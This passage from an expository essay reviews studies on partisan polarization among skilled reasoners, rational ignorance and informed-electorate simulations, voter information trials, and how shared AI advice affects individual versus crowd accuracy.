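Kahan's theory became influential partly because it explained a pattern in surveys. Kahan and colleagues had found in 2012 that more numerate Democrats worried more about climate change and more numerate Republicans worried less. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in a large, nationally representative American survey. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they examined six issues and measured education by people's highest degree, the science classes they had taken, and their knowledge of basic scientific facts.

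Drummond and Fischhoff found that political or religious divisions over stem cell research, the big bang, human evolution and climate change were wider among more educated people. They found little such division over genetically modified food and nanotechnology at any level of education. These are correlations, and Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon University that one could only speculate about the causes.

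The four divided issues may not be typical. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres surveyed 691 people and then another 1,018 about 17 issues that Americans believe to be politically divisive. They measured cognitive sophistication by combining the cognitive reflection test, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and a test of whether people find profound meaning in randomly generated sentences. If skilled partisans use their skill to defend their side, sophistication should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The table shows how sophistication correlated with accepting the scientific view on five of the issues.

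| Issue | Democrats, sample 1 | Republicans, sample 1 | Democrats, sample 2 | Republicans, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Big bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Sophistication reliably correlated with the scientific view in opposite directions for the two parties on only three issues (global warming, evolution and the big bang), and only in the second sample. Counting each issue separately for each party and sample gives 68 cases. Sophistication correlated positively with the scientific view in 40 of them, negatively in 6, and not reliably in 22. Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they asked people to judge arguments about climate change as partisans would. More sophisticated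 people were, if anything, less polarized in their judgments.

Their test for opposite directions is strict, though, because beliefs can also move apart when sophistication changes only one party's views. In the first sample, more sophisticated Democrats accepted global warming more readily, while sophistication made no difference to Republicans, who accepted it less to begin with. The gap was therefore wider among sophisticated people. On 12 of the 17 issues, sophistication mattered more for one party than for the other. The survey is strong evidence that skill rarely leads people away from science, but weaker evidence that it leaves political gaps unchanged.

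### Trust can divide people who reason well

The gap between educated partisans can widen without any bias. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% on whether a chemical is dangerous, and a government agency publishes a series of independent reports that all find it dangerous. Ann thinks each report has a 60% chance of being right. Bob thinks the agency has a political agenda and that each report has only a 45% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies Ann's odds that the chemical is dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and Bob's by 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82.

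| Reports read | Ann's belief that the chemical is dangerous | Bob's belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 3 | 77% | 35% | 42 points |
| 10 | 98% | 12% | 86 points |

Ann and Bob both update correctly, yet people like them who read the most reports end up furthest apart. In a survey, well-informed partisans would therefore disagree more than poorly informed ones. Ann and Bob would diverge even if Bob thought the agency's reports were worthless rather than misleading, because he would stay at 50% while Ann went to 98%. People can also move apart by hearing different reports, for example from newspapers that suit their politics or AI systems that flatter their views.

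Some survey evidence fits this account. Drummond told PsyPost (2017) that people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to agree with the scientific consensus on all the issues examined, whether they were liberal or conservative. That doesn't prove trust causes agreement, because people may also come to trust scientists who agree with them. Trust also can't easily explain the results of the experiments with tables, in which participants saw the numbers themselves and only had to interpret them.

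A course on reasoning may bring Bob closer to Ann if he has misread the evidence. But if he has a mistaken view of the agency, a course that only made him more diligent about reading reports would push him further from her. He needs evidence about the agency's record, such as how often its past reports proved correct.

### What disagreement does to a group's accuracy

Polarization usually harms a group that needs to agree, but its effect on crowd accuracy depends on who is in the group. Suppose people are right 56% of the time when the answer suits their party and 47% when it doesn't, a gap close to the one Stagnaro and colleagues found. Suppose also that training raises individual accuracy by 5 points on average. In one case it helps equally with both kinds of answer, as Stagnaro's results suggest, and in the other it helps only with answers that suit the person's party, as Kahan's theory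 implies. The last two columns show the expected share of correct votes.

| | Right when the answer suits them | Right when it doesn't | Group split evenly between parties | Group with 90% from one party, when the answer suits the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 47% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Training helps with all answers | 61% | 52% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Training helps only with welcome answers | 66% | 47% | 56.5% | 48.9% |

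In the evenly split group, it makes no difference whether Kahan is right, because some members always welcome the correct answer and their extra accuracy offsets the others' bias. In the one-party group it matters a lot. If everyone votes independently and the group is very large, its majority is nearly always wrong before training when the correct answer is unwelcome. Training makes that majority right if it helps with all answers, but not if it helps only with welcome ones.

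Opposite biases also cancel when people estimate quantities, because one party guesses too high and the other too low. This works only if somebody pools the two sides' estimates, and only to the extent that the biases are similar in size.

Even a group drawn from one party can improve by exchanging estimates. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, reports two online experiments in which groups of only Democrats or only Republicans answered factual questions known to divide the parties. People answered, saw the estimates of others in their own party, and could then revise their answers. The groups became more accurate and the gap between the parties narrowed, although many theories of polarization imply that such groups should become more extreme.

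The explanation is probably that the people with the worst estimates revise the most, as Becker and Centola had found for non-political questions. Suppose three Democrats guess 90, 80 and 40 when the truth is 100. The most accurate moves 10% of the way towards the average of the other two, the next 20% and the least accurate 50%. Their new guesses are 87, 77 and 62.5, and their average rises from 70 to 75.5. If three Republicans guess 110, 120 and 160 and revise in the same way, their average falls from 130 to 124.5. The gap between the parties shrinks from 60 to 49, although nobody has heard from the other side.

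This depends on inaccurate people being willing to revise their estimates, which may be less likely in a heated argument than when looking at a number on a screen. In a related experiment, Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) had liberals and conservatives interpret a NASA graph of climate data together. Exchanging estimates made both sides more accurate and eliminated the difference between them. When the researchers displayed party logos or told people the politics of others in their network, people learned less from one another and the parties stayed further apart. That supports Kahan's advice to keep party symbols away from factual questions, even if he was wrong about numeracy.

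Groups can also benefit from political differences when they write something together. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and James Evans (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' leanings from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative articles. Articles written by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those written by editors who leaned the same way. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in science articles. On the pages where editors discuss changes, polarized teams debated at greater length than moderate teams, stayed closer to the content and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

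Shi and colleagues did not assign editors to articles, so part of the difference may reflect which articles attract editors from both sides. Wikipedia editors are also volunteers who work under rules about sources and neutrality, and those who can't tolerate the other side may leave. A town council has fewer such rules and can't select members for patience. The result still suggests that a group with opposed members can do well if it makes them answer one another's arguments, and that this matters more to the quality of its work than whether they end up agreeing.

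## Better informed voters and the governments they choose

On a council of five, one member's vote can easily decide the outcome. A single vote is far less likely to decide a national election, where millions vote, so each voter gains much less by learning the facts or thinking them through.

### Why voters have little reason to learn

The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that it is irrational for most citizens to gather information just to vote well, because choosing the right party makes a difference only if that one vote decides the election. Economists call the resulting lack of information rational ignorance. Bryan Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, imagines a voter who, if she studied politicians' voting records for an hour, would switch to a candidate whose policies are worth $100 more to her.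 If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of that hour is a hundredth of a cent.

Downs allowed exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close race, want to influence other people's votes, or lobby the government. Everyone would benefit from living among well-informed voters, but each person gets that benefit whether or not they become informed themselves, so the decision to become informed is a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players.

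The hundredth of a cent is only the voter's own gain. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of five million people, a one-in-a-million chance of electing that candidate is worth $500 to the public. A voter who cares about other people then has a good reason to spend the hour.

If a course taught people to read voting records in half the time, they would still gain almost nothing personally from reading them, so on Downs's account most people still wouldn't. They might make better use of the information that reaches them anyway through conversation and the news. In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, Ilya Somin expects only modest results from efforts to inform voters and would rather change their incentives. People choosing which town or state to live in have more reason to find out how well each is governed, because they decide for themselves whether to move.

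Caplan thinks voters are systematically biased about economics, which he considers a worse problem than ignorance. In a 1996 survey, 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same 37 questions about the economy, and their answers differed significantly on 34. For example, 89% of the economists but only 26% of the public attributed a recent jump in oil prices to supply and demand. People who merely lacked information would make mistakes in every direction, but the public consistently leaned towards distrust of markets and foreign trade.

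Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, argues that voters make such errors because they enjoy the beliefs and a single vote is unlikely to decide an election. Suppose that believing in tariffs gives each voter $10 worth of comfort, and that having tariffs would cost each voter $1,000. A voter is better off keeping the belief as long as her chance of deciding the election is below 1%. If everyone reasons this way, tariffs win and each voter ends up $990 worse off. The same people can be careful when their own mistakes would be expensive. A doctor might like to think that he operates just as well when drunk, but acting on that belief would soon bring lawsuits.

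On this view, a course in reasoning teaches people a skill they won't use when they vote. The survey is slightly more encouraging. The gap between economists and the most educated members of the public was 77% of the gap for people with average education, and for the least educated it was 133%. But the survey compared people who already differed, so it doesn't by itself show that education narrowed the gap, and even the most educated were still far from the economists.

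Jeffrey Friedman objects, in Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn't Self-Evident; Mistake Isn't Deliberate* (2006), that Caplan assumes voters know their beliefs are wrong and offers no evidence for it. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* also argues that the errors come from ignorance that nobody chose. The case for free trade isn't obvious, and most people have never heard it properly explained. If ignorance is the cause, teaching should help. Caplan replies in effect that it often doesn't, because students learn the material for the exam and only a fraction come to believe it, but he bases this on his impression as a teacher rather than on measurement.

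### Whether voters' mistakes cancel out

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best known case for not worrying about any of this in *The Rational Public* (1992). If uninformed voters err at random, their errors cancel and the informed decide the election. Take an electorate of a million in which 100,000 people are informed and prefer the better candidate by 60,000 to 40,000. The other 900,000 toss coins. Their votes will typically split within about 500 of an even 450,000 each, which is nowhere near enough to overturn a lead of 20,000. Informing everybody would change the margin but not the winner. (Condorcet's jury theorem relies on the same arithmetic.)

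The argument can fail if the uninformed lean even slightly towards the worse candidate. The informed voters' lead can offset this only until about 51.1% of the uninformed favour that candidate. At 52%, the worse candidate leads among the uninformed by 36,000 votes and wins. Informing another 100,000 people would then be enough to elect the better candidate, so more information helps precisely when voters' mistakes tend in the same direction, as Caplan says they do.

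Voters can make mistakes in the same direction even when they are neither biased nor ignorant. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) traces this to asymmetric evidence. Suppose a policy is equally likely to work or fail, and each voter sees a piece of evidence that looks favourable 90% of the time if the policy works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Voters who see favourable evidence correctly conclude that the policy will probably work, and those who see unfavourable evidence correctly conclude that it probably won't. Each voter is right 65% of the time overall, but when the policy is bad, about 60% of the electorate votes for it.

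### Simulating an informed electorate

Researchers can use survey data to make a rough guess at how an election would turn out if voters were better informed. Nicholas Miller used American election surveys to simulate both referendums on political issues and elections in which people voted according to where they thought the candidates stood. The two gave nearly the same results, which suggests that voters' mistakes about candidates mostly cancel out.

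Larry Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter*, describes a more demanding test, which he ran on the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how votes varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics, and then predicted how each person would have voted if "fully informed". Here is a simplified version with two groups of equal size:

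| | Share who are well informed | Well informed who back the incumbent | Poorly informed who back the incumbent | Actual vote for the incumbent | Simulated informed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Farmers | 20% | 30% | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone | 50% | | | 59% | 50% |

In the real elections, voters' probability of choosing a given candidate differed, on average, by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if they had been fully informed. Much, but not all, of this difference cancelled out across the electorate. Bartels estimated that Democrats did almost two points better than they would have with informed voters, and incumbent presidents almost five points better, which is more than the margin in many presidential elections.

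In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to policy opinions in the 1988 and 1992 surveys. He found that low and unevenly spread knowledge often makes polls misrepresent what the public would want if it were informed. The same problem appears in the table, where most farmers don't know enough to vote as informed farmers do, so the total reflects the nurses' considered views much better than the farmers'.

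The simulations' main weakness is their assumption that an uninformed farmer who learned more would vote like farmers who are already informed. Informed farmers may own bigger farms, or may follow politics because they were already strong partisans, and a survey can't record every such difference. Bartels also had to rely on interviewers' impressions of how much each person knew. And the simulations keep the candidates and their campaigns the same, though parties would probably offer a better informed public something different.

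### Telling voters how their politicians have done

Field trials avoid the first of these problems because the researchers choose at random whom to inform. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest coordinated set of these trials. Seven teams planned trials with a common design and committed in advance to publishing the combined result, whatever it was. The Indian trial was not completed, leaving six in five countries.

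In the two months before an election, the researchers privately gave people facts about the politicians or parties in power, using flyers, text messages or videos, and showed how these compared with others. In Brazil, Mexico and one of two Ugandan trials, the facts concerned irregularities in local government finances. In Benin they concerned how active legislators were in the National Assembly, and in Burkina Faso the quality of local public services. The other Ugandan trial covered candidates' policy positions and professional experience. In most trials, the researchers first asked people what they believed, so they could tell whether the facts would be good or bad news to each person.

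People in the trials had much to learn about their politicians, since their beliefs about a politician's record had a correlation of only 0.05 with the record itself. But neither good nor bad news had an average effect on vote choice or turnout that was distinguishable from zero. In a pooled sample of 24,007 observations, good news raised the share voting for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). The trials were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change of about 5 percentage points in vote choice or 4 in turnout. Dunning and colleagues also analysed the data in 18,886 other defensible ways, and fewer than 1% of these gave a significant effect on vote choice.

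The information did not change what people thought of politicians' honesty and effort, so it could hardly have changed their votes. In some trials, many people had trouble understanding it. Its effects did not detectably depend on how much people trusted the source. Politicians sometimes tried to discredit bad news, but the effects were also near zero where they didn't.

Some variations had more effect on votes. Three teams also presented the information at public events, where people could see that their neighbours had heard it too. Good news presented this way had a large effect, though most of it came from one trial, and bad news still had none. The second Ugandan trial changed votes for district councillors but not for district chairpersons.

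The best known success is from Brazil, where the federal government began in 2003 to choose towns by lottery and audit their spending. *Exposing corrupt politicians* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2008) compared towns where auditors found similar amounts of corruption, some audited before the 2004 election and some after. When auditors had found two corrupt practices, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 in towns with a local radio station. The Brazilian team in the coordinated trials gave people similar information individually and found no effect. Broadcasts may work better because they reach the whole town at once, give rival candidates something to campaign on, and get people talking.

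The near-zero results don't contradict Bartels's five-point estimate, because he was estimating the effect of a lifetime of following politics and the trials tested one message. But they suggest that an information campaign is a poor substitute for general political knowledge, and that a better flyer is unlikely to improve elections much.

### Politicians who adapt to informed voters

These trials reached voters shortly before an election, when politicians' records were already fixed. Over a longer period, politicians can adapt to what voters know. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014) shows that this adaptation can leave better informed voters worse off.

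In their main model, an incumbent serves one term, and then voters elect either her or a challenger to a second and last term. Voters want a policy of 0, and their loss from any other policy is the square of its distance from 0. A moderate politician always chooses 0. An extremist incumbent would like, say, 0.8, and an extremist challenger would like −0.8. Each politician is equally likely to be a moderate or an extremist, and voters can't tell which. In the last term an extremist faces no further election and chooses the policy she prefers, so voters try to elect whoever is more likely to be a moderate. Suppose everyone gives the first term 80% of the weight and the second 20%.

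If voters can see the policy, any choice other than 0 reveals that a politician is an extremist. To get re-elected, she would have to choose 0, as a moderate would, which would lower her payoff by 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. Losing the election would lower it by only 0.32 on average, so she chooses 0.8 for one term and then loses the election.

If voters see only how well off they are, which depends partly on luck, the incumbent has a reason to compromise. Each small step towards 0 makes voters slightly better off on average and so slightly raises her chance of re-election. With these numbers, she chooses 0.69.

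| | Informed voters | Uninformed voters |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist's policy in the first term | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Voters' expected cost in the first term | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a moderate governs in the second term | 75% | 55% |
| Voters' expected cost in the second term | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Weighted total | 0.288 | 0.250 |

Informed voters are much better at removing extremists, but extremists harm them more before being removed. When the voters become informed, their total loss rises to 0.288 because the extremist stops compromising. If she had kept choosing 0.69, it would have fallen to 0.224.

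The result reverses if both terms in office matter equally. Losing the election then lowers the extremist's payoff by 0.8, while imitating a moderate lowers it by only 0.32, so with informed voters she imitates a moderate and chooses 0. The voters' total loss is 0.16 when they are informed and 0.21 when they aren't. In general, if p is the chance that a politician is a moderate, an extremist imitates one when the weight on the second term is above 1/(5 − 3p), which is 29% in this example.

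Being less rational can help voters too. Critics often accuse voters of punishing politicians for droughts and other events beyond their control. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that some voters who make this mistake do better than rational ones when extremists are very extreme, probably face another extremist, and care little about the second term. An extremist whose policy is far from what voters want is very likely to lose to rational voters, so a small compromise hardly improves her chances. When voters also react to events like droughts, luck plays a larger part in the election and a small compromise is more likely to change the result, so she has more reason to make one.

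The model is highly simplified, with moderates who never behave strategically and a single voter who stands for the whole electorate. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita get similar results from a model in which politicians choose how hard to work, but they don't claim that real voters would be better off knowing less. They conclude that we can't judge how well a democracy works from facts about voters alone. That seems right, and it also applies to the simulations of informed electorates.

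### Voters who count the same news twice

In the model in *Correlation neglect, voting behaviour and information aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015), the harm from better reasoning comes from the way votes add up, and politicians play no part. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping sources as independent, as when someone reads the same news agency's story in two papers and feels twice as sure. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people do this.

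Voters choose between a left and a right policy, and the facts are equally likely to favour either one. Voters also lean left or right by differing amounts, but they would all agree on the choice if they knew the facts. A voter's leaning is a number v from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the facts are either −1 (favouring left) or 1 (favouring right). She votes for the right if v plus her expected value for the facts is above zero.

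Suppose each news report is right 70% of the time. After one report favouring the left, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a right-leaning voter changes sides only if her v is below 0.4. After two independent reports favouring the left, the odds are 49 to 9, the expected value is −0.69, and she changes sides if her v is below 0.69. When the two reports are really one, a rational voter with a v of 0.5 therefore stays with her side, and a voter who counts the report twice deserts it. Here is an electorate that leans right, in a case where the left policy is correct and everyone's second report merely repeats the first:

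| Voters | Share of electorate | Vote left if rational | Vote left if they count the report twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium left | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Weak leaning either way | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Medium right | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| Strong right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 48% | 59% |

If the left policy is correct, the rational electorate chooses the wrong policy, while the electorate that counts the news twice chooses the correct one. If the right policy is correct, both electorates choose it, with 68% and 69% of the vote. Every medium voter who counts a report twice is making a mistake by her own standards, but the mistake makes her vote depend on evidence that is correct 70% of the time, instead of only on her leaning. Levy and Razin prove that under majority rule such an electorate does at least as well as a rational one whenever its preferences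 are symmetric or shift steadily towards one side. They show in an online appendix that similar results hold when voters think strategically about when their vote matters.

Other mistakes don't have this benefit. In Levy and Razin's version of confirmation bias, people sometimes misread a second, conflicting report as agreeing with the first. This moves some right-leaning voters left and equally many left-leaning voters right, so in a symmetric electorate the result is the same as if everyone were rational. Counting news twice can also do harm when people pool their information before deciding, because the whole group then behaves like one overconfident person. Levy and Razin cite work by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein in which such a group can do worse than an individual.

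The benefit also depends on voters wanting the same policy once they know the facts, which is more plausible for flood defences than for abortion. Where they do, the effect of a course depends on what it teaches. If voters in the example learned only to notice that their two reports were the same, the left's share would fall from 59% to 48% and the electorate would choose the wrong policy. If they also learned to find an independent second report, and the weak leaners were evenly divided, the left would get 57% and win.

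## How AI advice changes individual and crowd accuracy

In Levy and Razin's model, voters who share a news report can be misled together. People who ask the same few AI systems for advice are in a similar position. The advice may make each person more accurate but also give them all the same mistakes, so the group's decisions may not improve.

### People working with an AI

The early evidence on individuals mostly concerns older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with an AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

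One of the experiments suggests why. Its AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

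As AI systems improve, more tasks will fall into that second group. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code new experiments, this time only ones that used generative AI. In 420 papers, nearly all more recent, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a job, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents could also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only about 30 at each stage.

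AI advice can also make people less accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had AI advice answered "I don't know" about 30 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by about 17 points. Raising the stakes reduced the accuracy loss to about 11 points. The advice must often have been wrong for accuracy to fall this far, so we can infer little from the size of the loss about the effect of good advisers. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more to a group, because committee members who repeat a wrong answer add error to a vote that they would not have added by abstaining.

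### Correct advice that people turn down

People working with AI could do badly because they trust it too much or too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which 1,229 people made 41,809 choices while diagnosing skin lesions, judging news headlines, looking for faked videos or predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Both figures mostly reflect people's habit of sticking with their first answer.

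Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require people to judge advice. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. The table shows roughly what happens under the two procedures in the 34 of 100 cases where the first person and the AI disagree. In the other 66, they agree and the procedures give much the same result.

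| | Cases | Right when the first person takes advice | Right when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disagrees and is right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI disagrees and is wrong | 13 | 10 | 6 |

The second person accepts the AI's mistakes more often, but the AI makes few of them. Across all ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice, with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. The gain was largest for the least accurate third of people (8 points) and smallest for the most accurate third (1.9 points).

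If everyone's errors are independent, a formula gives the procedure's accuracy. Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. Then the final decision is right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. With p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to 0.826, so the procedure is more accurate than either the people or the AI. A person who took advice the way people in the datasets did would be right about 75% of the time.

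The formula is the same as for a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. Like Condorcet's theorem, it therefore assumes that voters make errors independently. In the datasets, second people sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People apparently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Replacing 0.7 in the example with these two rates lowers the procedure's accuracy to about 80%, the same as the AI's.

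The procedure also loses its advantage when the AI is very accurate. When two people who are each right 70% of the time agree with each other, they are right 84% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, two people who overrule it usually make the decision worse. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the procedure is right 89% of the time. The AI systems in these datasets were right between 52% and 87% of the time, and many current systems would do better. Organizations may still want a person to decide, because the law requires it or somebody has to answer for the decision, but this reduces accuracy.

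The procedure also needs a second person to decide between 22% and 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset. An employer could limit this extra work by giving the disputed cases to a few experts, since the second person's accuracy mattered a good deal. But if that person is hardly better than a coin toss, as people were at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI's advice with an explanation can work better. Nobody in these studies broke a tie, because Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing up judgments that people had already made alone. A doctor who knows that she has been given a case because a colleague and an AI disagree might look at it more carefully, or guess which of them said what.

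### A good assistant and a bad one

The simulation concerns yes-or-no decisions by one or two people, so it doesn't show how advice affects a larger crowd. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast the same six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Tetlock, who had helped run the Good Judgment Project, was one of the researchers.

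Two groups could talk to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers told one version to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. On its own, the overconfident assistant forecast almost six times as many arrivals by sea as there were. A third group had an older, much weaker model that gave no forecasts. No group worked without AI, so the study compares strong assistants with a weak one.

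The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%. The researchers suspect that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, and even a poor estimate rules out the wildest guesses. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues, such an estimate would reduce noise but add a shared bias, so it would help individuals more than it would help a crowd.

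The results for the crowd, represented by the median forecast, depend on a single question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some people seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin. The table gives errors with and without this question (lower is better).

| | Average person, all six questions | Median forecast, all six | Average person, without Bitcoin | Median forecast, without Bitcoin |
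|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

With all six questions, the bad assistant seems to have helped the crowd most. Without the Bitcoin question, it still reduced the average person's error by 29% but nearly doubled the crowd's. The good assistant reduced both errors. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so they conclude only that AI advice did not consistently harm the crowd. It would be hard to conclude more from six questions. But the results in the last two columns are what one would expect if a bad adviser replaces many people's separate errors with one shared error.

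### A hundred people and one adviser

A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors correlate at 0.1. By the correlation formula, their average has a typical error of 3.3. An AI with a typical error of 6, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, then advises all of them. Each person sensibly gives the AI's estimate a weight of 74% and their own 26%. The third and fourth rows of the table assume that five equally accurate AI systems each advise 20 people.

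| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI advice | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Everyone asks the same AI | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| People ask five AIs whose errors correlate at 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| People ask five AIs whose errors correlate at 0.2 | 5.1 | 2.8 |

Advice from one AI halves each person's error but increases the crowd's error by more than a third. As with the five committee members who all read one report, the crowd's loss of accuracy disappears if somebody averages people's own estimates before adding the AI's, which gives an error of 2.9. Berger and colleagues' procedure also keeps judgments separate until somebody counts them.

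If the AI's typical error is below about 3.7, the crowd becomes more accurate even when everyone asks the same AI, because the shared error is smaller than the crowd's own. Shared advice also harms the crowd's accuracy only if its members know a fair amount between them and somebody pools their answers. Someone deciding alone about a mortgage is not harmed by other people asking the same AI.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

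The last two rows of the table differ only in how similar the AI systems' errors are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured this similarity by having three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, although three different companies had built them. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the typical error of one model by only 8%. The result was almost the same when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

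Part of this correlation would show up among any forecasters. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two people each toss their own coin on every question to choose between 40% and 60%, and half of the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.96 even though their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those come from other research on other questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are more alike than people are. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared mistakes.

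*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring, across many models' answers to multiple-choice questions, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The paper finds that errors are substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more alike. Asking another leading model would therefore be a poor check on the first one's answer.

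Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had already spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Users' forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. Once he accounted for that, the remaining shift towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it can't rule out a modest one. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters. Their pooled forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy the models.

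If the models' errors are alike, the most useful model to add to a pool is one that errs differently. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* with five newer models and 113 forecasting questions. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models. The best division took two forecasts from an open model specially trained in forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

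Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best available pool scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could stand in for the other. Grok 4 resembles Dora, the less skilled judge whose errors made her the better partner for Ann. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the winning pool using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so luck probably inflated its score.

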